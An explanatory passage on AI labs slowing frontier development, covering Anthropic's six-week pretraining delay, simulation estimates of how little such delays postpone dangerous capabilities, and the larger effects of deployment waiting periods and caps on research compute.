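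The figures are much weaker evidence about research progress, because they cover one week and only some reinforcement learning workloads, and they count chips rather than results. Researchers may have filled the chips with experiments they had earlier considered not worth running. The starting point was also unusual, since most of the Astra computation in the preceding weeks had gone to testing new safety and security measures. A better measure would be how many useful findings the replacement experiments produced, which OpenAI has not reported.

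### Anthropic's delayed training run

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its parameters. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, in a passage quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026).

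By contrast, the AI Futures Project's modelling, as reported in Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, suggests that the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. The two assessments are compatible because a six-week delay can matter a lot for which company releases a model first and still have little effect on when the technology arrives.

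The effect is small mainly because research continues during the delay. If algorithms improve threefold a year, six weeks of progress makes training about 13% more efficient. This shortens a 90-day run to 79 days, recovering 11 of the 42 lost days. If algorithms improve ninefold a year, the saving is 20 days. Meanwhile, the company can use the idle chips for experiments and keep improving its existing models.

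The estimate comes from a simulation, and nobody will observe what would have happened without the delay. It could also fail to account for how a late run delays whatever researchers would have learned from it. If those lessons are essential to further progress, a six-week delay could set research back by considerably more than three days.

Slowing the use of new models appears to matter more than delaying one run. Amodei proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model for AI research, and Anthropic will try a 14-day version. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. The total delay is longer than a single wait because the rule applies to each new model in turn, but it is limited because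 researchers can continue to use the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

Cutting experiment compute has an even larger effect. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, roughly estimate that capping capabilities research at 15% of a company's compute, starting in January 2027, would delay the intelligence explosion by a year. Their example company spends 64% of its compute on this research, so it would keep less than a quarter of its research chips. With γ = 0.4 and labour unchanged, research effort in the production function falls to 43% of its former level if σ is 0.5, and to 56% if σ is 1.

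The three estimates aren't independent, because they all come from the same group's models or from people using them. In both the estimates and the OpenAI episode, a company that can't do a particular training run can usually use its chips for something else, but a company with fewer research chips has to give up experiments.
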